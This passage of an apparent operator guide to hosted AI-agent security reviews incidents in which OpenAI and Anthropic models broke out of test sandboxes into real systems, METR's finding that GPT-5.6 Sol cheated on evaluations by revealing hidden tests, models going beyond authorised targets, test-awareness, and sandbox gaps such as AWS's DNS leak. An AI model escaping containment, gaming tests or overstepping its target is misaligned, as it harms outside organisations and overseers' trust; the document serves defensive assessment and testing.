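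How well OpenAI's safeguards worked was outside the scope of METR's review. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions except where noted. So most of the account of who noticed what inside OpenAI depends on OpenAI's own statements. But Hugging Face's announcement confirms that the company detected the intrusion and went public before OpenAI had made the connection.

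The review also had a shared dependency, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they gave most of the reading to the model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but says it might have missed them.

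OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But someone still has to stop the run after an alert. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the allegation.

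### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest of which dated to April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

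The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's records for up to three months, and the company found it within two days of looking. The log had recorded the events, but they went unnoticed because nobody was reading it for this purpose.

A mistaken assumption seems to have caused much of this. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that the test environment had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left access open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, knew about it. Anthropic says checking every route beforehand, or monitoring the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. People who think an environment is sealed have less reason to do either. The false statement also misled Claude, which at first treated the real companies' systems as part of the exercise.

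One safeguard that did act at the time belonged to an outside party, the public software registry where Claude had planted its malware. The registry's security system removed the malware after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.

### What follows for customers

Neither incident shows that a customer's agent can escape the sandbox in OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial service. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products, and Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to customer data. Both companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the rest ran a model that is available to customers, GPT-5.6 Sol, but without its usual safeguards.

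After the incident, OpenAI tested how much those safeguards matter. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness from its products. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These figures come from OpenAI itself, and they cover only how often a model tries to escape or how often a reviewer would catch it, not how well the sandbox holds when an attempt goes ahead, such as one prompted by hidden instructions on a web page.

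The incidents give operators a reason to doubt that a vendor would notice a quiet leak quickly. Two well-funded companies with skilled staff believed their test environments were sealed and took weeks or months to learn otherwise. They may watch their commercial services more closely. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on its own staff's coding agents rather than on research of this kind. An operator can ask what monitoring covers its sessions, but the July record gives it little reason to assume they are safe just because the vendor hasn't reported a problem.

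Agents were also much more likely to look for a way out when they were stuck. OpenAI's version of the test had 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Ziv Karliner, whose company Pillar Security works on agent security, argues in SC Media that the test did not represent a typical business deployment, but he still advises companies to test what an agent does when they block its task or one of its tools fails. An operator could do this with the repository task by asking for a fix that depends on a file the agent cannot reach, then checking what else the agent tried.

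Operators should also decide in advance how they would investigate an incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. An operator who relies on the vendor for the agent, the log and the model that reads the log could find all three unhelpful during the same incident.

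### Taking the model and the hosting from different companies

An operator can try to reduce shared failures by buying the model from one company and the hosting from another. This helps only if different companies run the sandbox and the log. Suppose an operator calls Claude through Anthropic's API while a cloud company runs the harness, the sandbox and the log. Isolation and logging still depend on one company, though a different one. Anthropic would have some record of requests to the model and its answers, but not of network traffic inside the host's systems.

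A more useful split leaves the harness and session log with Anthropic and puts the sandbox on machines the operator rents from another company, which is a form of the operator-run sandbox. The company that rents out those machines can keep its own network record. Someone who stole an administrator's account at one company could no longer open the sandbox and also erase both the session log and the network record.

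If this split reduced the share of isolation failures that also stop the log from recording them from 30% to 5%, the chance of an unnoticed failure would fall from 0.67% to about 0.2% a year. But the operator would have to connect two companies' systems and might make mistakes. If those mistakes caused isolation to fail in 3% of years instead of 2%, the chance of an unnoticed failure would be 0.29% a year, still less than half the original figure. Isolation would have to fail in almost 7% of years before the split lost its advantage on this measure.

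But an operator may also care about failures that someone notices. In the same example, the chance of one doubles, from about 1.3% to 2.7% a year. That may be a good trade for an operator who can limit the damage by cancelling a stolen token within the hour. It is a bad trade if the agent handles medical records, because discovering a leak does not make the records private again.

Anthropic's incidents show how checks can be missed when two companies share the work. Anthropic attributes the open internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have assumed the other was checking. Keeping everything in one company doesn't solve the problem, since OpenAI ran its own test environment and still lost control of it. But an operator who splits the work has to decide who tests each route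 out of the sandbox, and make sure that person doesn't assume the other company has done it.

A host can also be right that its isolation worked even though a customer's sandbox was open to outsiders. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the customer had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code there. Modal said its isolation had worked, and OpenAI's account agrees. An operator that moves its sandbox to a separate host likewise becomes responsible for restricting access to it.

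Matching the two companies' records takes work too. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them before it could put events in order. An operator comparing a session log with a host's network record would need accurate timestamps in both and a way to tell which session made which connection.

The two companies may also be less separate than they look. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. A cloud company that owns part of a model developer has less reason to publicise that developer's mistakes, so using two companies reduces the conflict of interest less than the operator might hope. The investment matters less for shared failure, because owning shares does not give one company's administrators access to the other's logs. A technical tie would matter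 more, for example if the developer rents machines from the same cloud company or both companies use software with the same flaw.

A single vendor can also reduce shared failures. OpenAI's main security lesson from July was to use several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and it now places two separate layers of network isolation around its riskiest research. An operator that stays with one vendor can ask whether any single account can both loosen a sandbox's network rules and delete entries from its log. If the vendor says yes or cannot answer, the operator has a strong reason to keep its own record.

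## Testing: what the vendor tested and who checked it

Unlike a log, which shows an operator what its agent has already done, a test is supposed to find faults before the agent has a live access token. But when a vendor writes that it has "tested" its agents, it may have tested any of the four things below.

| What someone tested | What that means for the GitHub task | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
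| The model alone | Send the model coding questions or harmful requests and score its replies | The vendor, and anyone with access to the model |
| The model in the vendor's harness | Give the model a shell and files and watch what it does | The vendor, and outsiders who can use the harness |
| The platform's security controls | Try to break out of a container, read another customer's files or get a secret out of the vault | The vendor, and testers it authorises |
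| The operator's configuration | Run this agent with this token, these network rules and these approval settings | The operator |

A good result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses every harmful request can still run in a container with a security flaw, and even a perfect container won't stop an agent from pushing a bad patch with a token the operator gave it.

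### What a system card covers

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, speed up AI research or attack software, and how it handles requests that break Anthropic's rules. These are mostly tests of the model alone.

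Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, in Claude Code and in a setting where the model operates a computer. These tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. None of these tests included attacks on the vault or on the separation between customers' containers, and none could have used an operator's own network rules. An operator can check how far any card applies by searching it for the name of the hosted service and noting which harness each agent test used.

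Testing a model without production safeguards makes it look worse than it would in the finished product, which is the safer error. Other test conditions can make it look better than it will when an operator deploys it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its consumer site, claude.ai, than through the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). The claude.ai system prompt includes safety instructions, so an operator that writes its own prompt for an agent may not get the same result.

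An operator may not be able to tell from a model's name which safeguards apply, or even which model replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released under two names, with stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity in Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a response from the older Opus 4.8 instead. If the hosted service does the same, an agent repairing a security flaw could run partly on a model the operator never tried.

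One of Anthropic's newer tests is closer to what worries operators. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newer models behave much better when they get stuck, but because Anthropic weakened the test sandbox, the results don't measure the strength of the sandbox that customers use.

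The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might avoid a trap only because it recognises it as one. The 3.1% figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from this.

Vendors sometimes revise their conclusions because of events outside the tests. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The tested model may also have helped with the testing. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6.

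### How test choices change a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for the amount of reasoning, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row.

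| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high reasoning effort, changing the harness added 45 points to Astra's score. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still beat its best score on the Standard harness by 34 points.

ARC Prize treats both scores as valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. An operator that rents the vendor's harness would learn more from the adapter score, if the hosted service keeps the model's reasoning and condenses conversations the same way the adapter does.

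Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, since it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) about Sol five weeks earlier.

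Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that Sol completes half the time, but Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate had no data left. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

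The ARC-AGI-3 scores and the time horizon measure capability rather than safety. The cheating is more useful for an operator to know about than the time horizon. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same harness, so an operator that asks an agent running on Sol to make failing tests pass should check whether it fixed the bug or altered the tests.

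Safety scores depend on test choices too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. Real attackers also study what failed and try something else.

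After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. Astra did so 0% of the time, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it also ran without those safeguards. An operator given a figure like this should ask whether production safeguards were on, how many attempts the figure covers and what counted as going beyond the target.

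### What outside testers may see and publish

Outside assurance means a test or audit by an organization other than the vendor or the operator. Its value depends on what the assessor is allowed to see, who chooses and pays the assessor, and who decides what the assessor can publish.

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and updated its answers to a questionnaire. That is more than a customer gets, and the raw reasoning matters because a model may write there that it is holding back. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for secrets, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It also says that OpenAI could legally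 have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract extracts that require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI defines confidential information to include the output of unreleased models and the assessor's own findings from using them. OpenAI invites the assessors and offers to pay them all, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct pressure, but an assessor that wants to be invited back still has a reason to please OpenAI, as the Gujarat auditors had to please the companies they audited.

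The right to approve publication matters most if a vendor hires several assessors. In the earlier worked example, an unsound sandbox had a 30% chance of passing an outside test, and a single pass raised the operator's confidence that the sandbox was sound from 80% to 93%. If a vendor commissioned three independent tests and published only a pass, an unsound sandbox would have a 66% chance of passing at least one, so the published pass would raise the operator's confidence only to 86%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, but an operator can ask how many assessments the vendor commissioned and whether it published them all.

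Outside testers may also receive a different model from the one customers use. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as pre-release testers of the model behind Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi says METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing that version is a cautious way to check for dangerous abilities, but the results would be a poor basis for predicting how often the released model oversteps its instructions.

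The developers have set out their own view of such work through an industry body. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes:

- **Confirmation:** the assessor repeats some of the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning.
- **Robustness:** the assessor applies its own methods, including deliberate attacks.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor lends the developer expertise or staff.

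Outside experts check the developer's claims only when their work is confirmation or robustness. A biologist who helps design a test improves it but doesn't check those claims. So when a vendor mentions outside experts, the operator needs to know what they did.

Outsiders can also check a vendor's testing without running any tests of their own. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to review its estimate of the worst that a malicious user could make them do. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments, which needed equipment that few organisations outside the large developers have. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it did not adopt. Such a review can find flaws in the reasoning, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts that it cannot catch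 mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

The Forum also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work well and that the field has no technical standards, which makes results hard to compare.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much people can rely on an audit.

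| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost and readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
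| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, log samples, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sustained concealment | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, constant monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
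| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the later dates assumed that serious investment would start soon. METR's work on Sol fits AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice. At that level, the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model it examined is the one customers get. Those two checks would answer many of an operator's questions about a system card.

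The scale applies to whole companies and covers the theft of user data, so an audit could examine the platform's security controls. It would not examine the operator's configuration at any level. Few operators could pay for even the cheapest audit themselves, so they will mostly read audits that the vendor arranged.

An audit can also go out of date before the auditor finishes it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and replaced it on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Many AAL-2 audits would take longer than those ten weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

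Brundage and colleagues disagree with the developers mainly about who controls an audit. The Frontier Model Forum would have developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and give them the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and, from AAL-3 upwards, to take no money from the company they audit. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they would gain if these audits became more common. Still, a company that sets the limits of an audit can keep the auditor away from its weakest part, and the Forum doesn't say how to prevent that.

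### What a SOC 2 report adds

A SOC 2 report is the document most likely to cover the platform's security controls. The vendor chooses and pays an independent accounting firm to write it under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Business customers can usually get a copy by signing a confidentiality agreement.

A type I report gives the accountants' opinion on whether the vendor designed suitable controls and had them in place on a particular date. A type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. If the vendor requires a manager to approve each engineer's access to the credential store, accountants preparing a type I report look at the rule and perhaps one example. For a type II report, they pick a sample of engineers from the whole period and look for the approvals. An operator should therefore ask for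 a type II report and read the list of tests and exceptions near the back as well as the opinion at the front.

The vendor writes the system description that the accountants examine. That description sets the scope of the SOC 2 report, so a report on a company's chat product might not cover its hosted agents. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor decides whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

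The dates a report covers matter as much as its scope. Anthropic launched Managed Agents in April 2026, so a report on a period that ended in March can't show that the service's controls worked. Vendors often cover the months since the last report with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. That letter is the vendor's own word, so the operator should give it no more weight than any other unsupported claim.

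The report may also not cover other companies' controls. If the vendor rents machines from a cloud company, the accountants can leave out that company's controls and list their assumptions about those controls instead. The operator then needs the cloud company's report as well.

The report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to run, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. These might include removing API keys when staff leave or restricting who can change network settings. The vendor's own controls may not work without them, so an operator that files the report without reading it could fail to run controls that it needs.

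Even a clean type II report contains little information about agents, because the accountants check whether people followed procedures. They do not usually try to break into another customer's container, and the standard does not require them to test what a model does when hidden text tells it to leak a file. For evidence of such testing, an operator could ask for the summary of a recent penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break in, and check that it names the hosted agent service.

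### What audit laws would tell an operator

Illinois and California measures on outside audits deal with AI developers and auditors rather than a customer's own agent. Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits of large developers. California's SB 813, in its 2025 text, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, which would help those developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. California's AB 1405, also in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to enrol in a state register and would create a way for people to report misconduct. An operator could use the register to look up the firm behind a vendor's audit.

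Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine no customer environments and still find that a company had kept every promise in the accord.

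Such audits could still give an operator better reason to believe that a vendor runs its tests as described. They would not show whether the operator left its network open or gave its agent a token for every repository in the company.

### Tests the operator can run itself

No vendor or auditor will test the operator's own configuration unless the operator asks, so the operator is responsible for testing it. The test should use a copy of the repository, made-up secrets and a token that works only on the copy. Everything else should match the live agent, including its instructions, network rules and approval settings.

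| Test | How to run it | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Give it old bugs with known fixes | The patch breaks something, or changes the tests to hide the bug |
| Wrong target | Ask for a fix that seems to belong in a second repository | It tries to change that repository without asking |
| Planted instruction | Hide text in a bug report telling it to send a fake secret to a server the operator owns | It tries to send the secret |
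| Impossible task | Ask for a fix that needs a password it does not have | It hunts for another password instead of reporting the problem |
| Approval | Request an action that should pause for a person | The action goes ahead without a pause |
| Emergency stop | Interrupt it halfway through a job | GitHub shows new activity after the stop |

If a network rule blocks the fake secret before it reaches the server, the operator should still record the attempt as a failure of the agent, because next time the agent might send a secret to a site the rule allows.

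A few clean runs prove less than they seem to. If an agent fails none of *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

*highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n*

Twenty clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, 100 clean runs with 3%, and 300 with 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time and does 50 jobs a day would fail about every other day. At Anthropic's rate of $0.08 an hour, 300 runs of 15 minutes each would cost $6 in running time, though model use would cost much more. An operator with a small budget should spend most of it testing for the failures that would do the most harm. It can limit the others by narrowing what the token permits, which works however the model behaves.

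The tests should also look like ordinary work, because recent models often suspect they are being tested. An operator can do this better than the vendor because it can use its own bug reports, file names and colleagues' writing style. A repository called "injection-test" would reveal the test. Reading a sample of real sessions after launch provides a further check, since the agent might behave differently when the work is real.

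Operators should repeat the tests whenever they change the model, instructions, tools or permissions. The vendor can also change the harness without changing the model's name, so a short set of tests is worth running every week even when nothing appears to have changed. Operators should record the date, model version and full environment settings with each result.

Small differences between models are hard to interpret. If the old model failed 2 runs in 100 and the new one failed 5, two equally reliable models would still show a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time. The operator will usually learn more from reading the five failed transcripts than from the count. Five clumsy patches may be tolerable, but one attempt to send out the fake secret is reason enough to stay on the old model for as long as the vendor offers it.

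## Isolation: what a sandbox promise covers

If an agent tries to send the fake secret to an outside server, the sandbox has to stop it. But a sandbox that completely separates customers from each other may still let files out to the internet, and the vendor can still call it "isolated". An operator therefore has to ask what the vendor isolates the agent's code from.

| Isolated from | What usually provides the barrier | What can happen if it fails |
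|---|---|---|
| Other customers | A separate container or virtual machine for each session | One customer's agent reads another's files |
| The host machine | A layer between the agent's code and the host's operating system | The agent takes over the machine that runs its sandbox |
| The internet | A firewall, and a proxy that checks each destination | The agent sends files to a stranger |
| Credentials | A vault outside the sandbox | Someone steering the agent steals a password and uses it elsewhere |
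| The vendor's staff and services | Access rules inside the company | Employees, or tools the vendor uses, read the operator's data |

### Containers, filters and small virtual machines

A container is a set of programs that can access only their own files, processes and network connections. Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. A serious kernel flaw can therefore let code in one container take over the machine and reach every other container on it.

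Vendors have two common ways to add a barrier. One is software called gVisor, which intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to do things like open a file or a network connection. gVisor handles most of these calls itself, so the agent's code has much less contact with the real kernel. The other is a microVM, a small virtual machine that gives each session its own kernel and that the processor helps isolate from the host. An attacker who breaks that kernel still needs another flaw to get out of the virtual machine.

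Anthropic's hosted sandboxes use gVisor, according to Pluto Security (2026), which recognised it from traces inside the sandbox. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs each agent session in a new microVM. Neither choice protects against an open network route, a password left in a file or an employee who can read the session log. A vendor that describes its virtual machines therefore has not answered an operator's question about internet access.

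### "Complete isolation" at AWS

AWS sells Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and hosting agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code that an agent writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The operator chooses a network mode. Public mode allows internet access. VPC (virtual private cloud) mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the operator configures. AWS originally described Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

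AWS had also promised complete isolation in its August 2025 launch post, *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, but there AWS meant isolation from other workloads and from the rest of its infrastructure. A reader who saw both promises could easily have taken evidence for one as evidence for the other.

The promise about other workloads seems to have held up. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) praises the microVMs and rates them above what other agent vendors provide. The network promise failed because Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections but still allowed DNS queries, which look up the addresses of internet names. BeyondTrust's researchers showed that data could get in and out through these queries. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same gap two and a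 half months later.

| Date | What happened | What an operator could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the gap, and AWS reproduced it | Only the old wording |
| 1 November | AWS deployed a fix | Nothing new |
| 17 November | AWS told BeyondTrust it had withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 sent its own report | Nothing new |
| 23 December | AWS told BeyondTrust it would change the description instead of the sandbox | Nothing new until the page changed |
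| Between then and 16 March 2026 | AWS changed the wording to "limited external network access" | That the promise was now weaker, if the operator reread the page |
| 16 March | BeyondTrust published | The gap, and AWS's advice to use VPC mode for full isolation |
| 15 April | AWS closed the gap | That Sandbox mode no longer had it, from an update to BeyondTrust's article |

Most of these dates come from BeyondTrust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* gives the same publication date, and Unit 42 confirms that AWS rewrote its guide. The closing date is less certain, because *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gębala, 2026) also reports that AWS tightened Sandbox mode but puts the change before 7 April.

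So AWS knew about the gap for about six and a half months while most of its customers had no way to know. For more than three of those months, AWS had reproduced the fault but had not yet decided to correct the description.

An operator would not have found the problem by trying a few forbidden addresses. When BeyondTrust's researchers first tried to reach an outside server, the sandbox reported a failed connection, which an operator would have counted as a pass. The researchers learned that traffic had got out only because they were watching the outside server. An operator that tests a network barrier should also watch the receiving server, or hire a tester who will.

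Sandbox mode could read and write files in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, because customers had asked for this access. S3 is outside the sandbox, so an operator whose agent opened a file there could see, without any special skill, that "no external access" was not literally true, and could have asked AWS what else the sandbox could reach. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, published before BeyondTrust's article, also pointed to an earlier public account of the S3 access.

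### AWS's defence

AWS told BeyondTrust that its services were "operating as expected". It said Sandbox mode allowed DNS queries because the mode needed them to reach S3, and that customers who wanted complete network isolation could use VPC mode. AWS thanked the researcher for prompting it to clarify the documentation.

AWS has a point about the size of the risk. The gap was useful only to an attacker who could already run code in the sandbox, and what the attacker could steal depended on the permissions the operator had given the interpreter. But hidden instructions in a spreadsheet might be enough to get code running, and AWS itself scored the fault 7.5 out of 10 for severity. The S3 explanation also looks weaker now. AWS later closed the gap, and a May 2026 copy of its *Resource management* still lists S3 access in Sandbox mode, so S3 access apparently did not depend on the gap. The gap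 may have been hard to close, since AWS had already withdrawn one fix for reasons it described only as "other factors".

The old wording may also have made a break-in more damaging. Unit 42 argues that operators who trusted the sandbox gave it permissions they would never have given an interpreter with internet access. AWS made this easy. BeyondTrust found that the default permissions in AWS's starter toolkit let the interpreter read every S3 bucket and stored secret in the customer's account. AWS has since added a warning that those permissions are for development and testing.

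Operators who rely on security bulletins may never have heard about any of this. AWS publishes bulletins for AgentCore and issued one in July for a different fault, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). BeyondTrust's timeline lists none for Sandbox mode, which would fit AWS's view that nothing was broken. Operators can protect themselves by saving a dated copy of every page they rely on and comparing it with the live page each month. A change from "no external access" to "limited external network access" is a good reason to call the vendor, even if the page does not explain it.

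Third-party summaries are a poor substitute because they can understate or overstate the risk. Tutorials Dojo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Cheat Sheet* (2025) still claimed "no external network access" in December, three months after AWS had reproduced the fault. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the incident database of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, describes the gap as unpatched, which has not been true since April.

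### Six hosts the customer had not listed

Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents in April 2026. Its researchers started their own sessions, had the agent run commands inside the sandbox, and tried to bypass the network controls.

The controls worked. The researchers had permitted only GitHub's API, and the sandbox blocked requests to other hosts. Removing the settings that send traffic through Anthropic's proxy did not let traffic bypass it, because a firewall blocked direct connections and the sandbox could not look up domain names by itself (the route AWS had left open). The sandbox holds a signed token that the proxy checks on every request, and a token copied from one container did not work in another. A request for the host machine's internal settings, which attackers often use to find credentials, got no reply.

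Pluto Security considers the vault the platform's strongest protection, though this assessment relies partly on Anthropic's own description. Its tests confirmed that the agent can read anything the operator puts in a file, an environment variable or the agent's instructions, so the vault doesn't protect passwords stored there.

These tests provide a good deal of evidence about the internet barrier and less about the barrier between customers. Pluto Security does not report trying to break gVisor or read another customer's files. An outsider could hardly try either safely on a live service without Anthropic's permission.

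The proxy token's list of hosts that the sandbox may reach included seven, although the researchers had permitted only one. Four of the other six appear to be Anthropic's own addresses, including a server for testing unreleased software. The remaining two, sentry.io and statsig.com, belong to companies that sell error monitoring and software-testing tools to many customers. None of the six appeared in the environment settings that Anthropic's service showed the customer.

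Pluto Security thinks the sandbox needs these hosts for error reports and similar work, and a follow-up article calls the extra access expected. The researchers do not report extracting any data through them. But an operator that had told its auditor "this agent can reach GitHub and nothing else" would have been wrong. Any program in the sandbox could also read the token, so an attacker who controlled the agent could learn exactly which hosts were open.

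Anthropic has since improved its documentation. In June, the first example in its setup guide still gave the sandbox unrestricted internet access. By late November, the guide began with limited networking and explained the risks of unrestricted access. It also said that with limited networking and no other settings, "no hosts are allowed", and did not mention the six hosts. Anthropic may have removed them, or the sentence may cover only the hosts that customers control. An operator can check by starting a session with an empty host list and reading the proxy token, if the token still lists the allowed hosts.

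### What the vendor itself can reach

A sandbox can keep outsiders out and still let the vendor read the agent's traffic. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's proxy decrypts the sandbox's web traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. This is a normal security measure that can help detect stolen data in a request to a permitted host. It also lets Anthropic's systems read whatever the agent sends through the proxy, including a password that the operator has written into a request.

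Unit 42 found that AWS's sandbox also had an outgoing route for the vendor, a link for uploading data to storage that AWS owns. AWS confirmed that its own software uses the link for service logs. The link allowed uploads to only one location, so it was not much use to an attacker, but AWS was describing the sandbox at the time as having no external access. Neither company seems to have counted its own services as "external".

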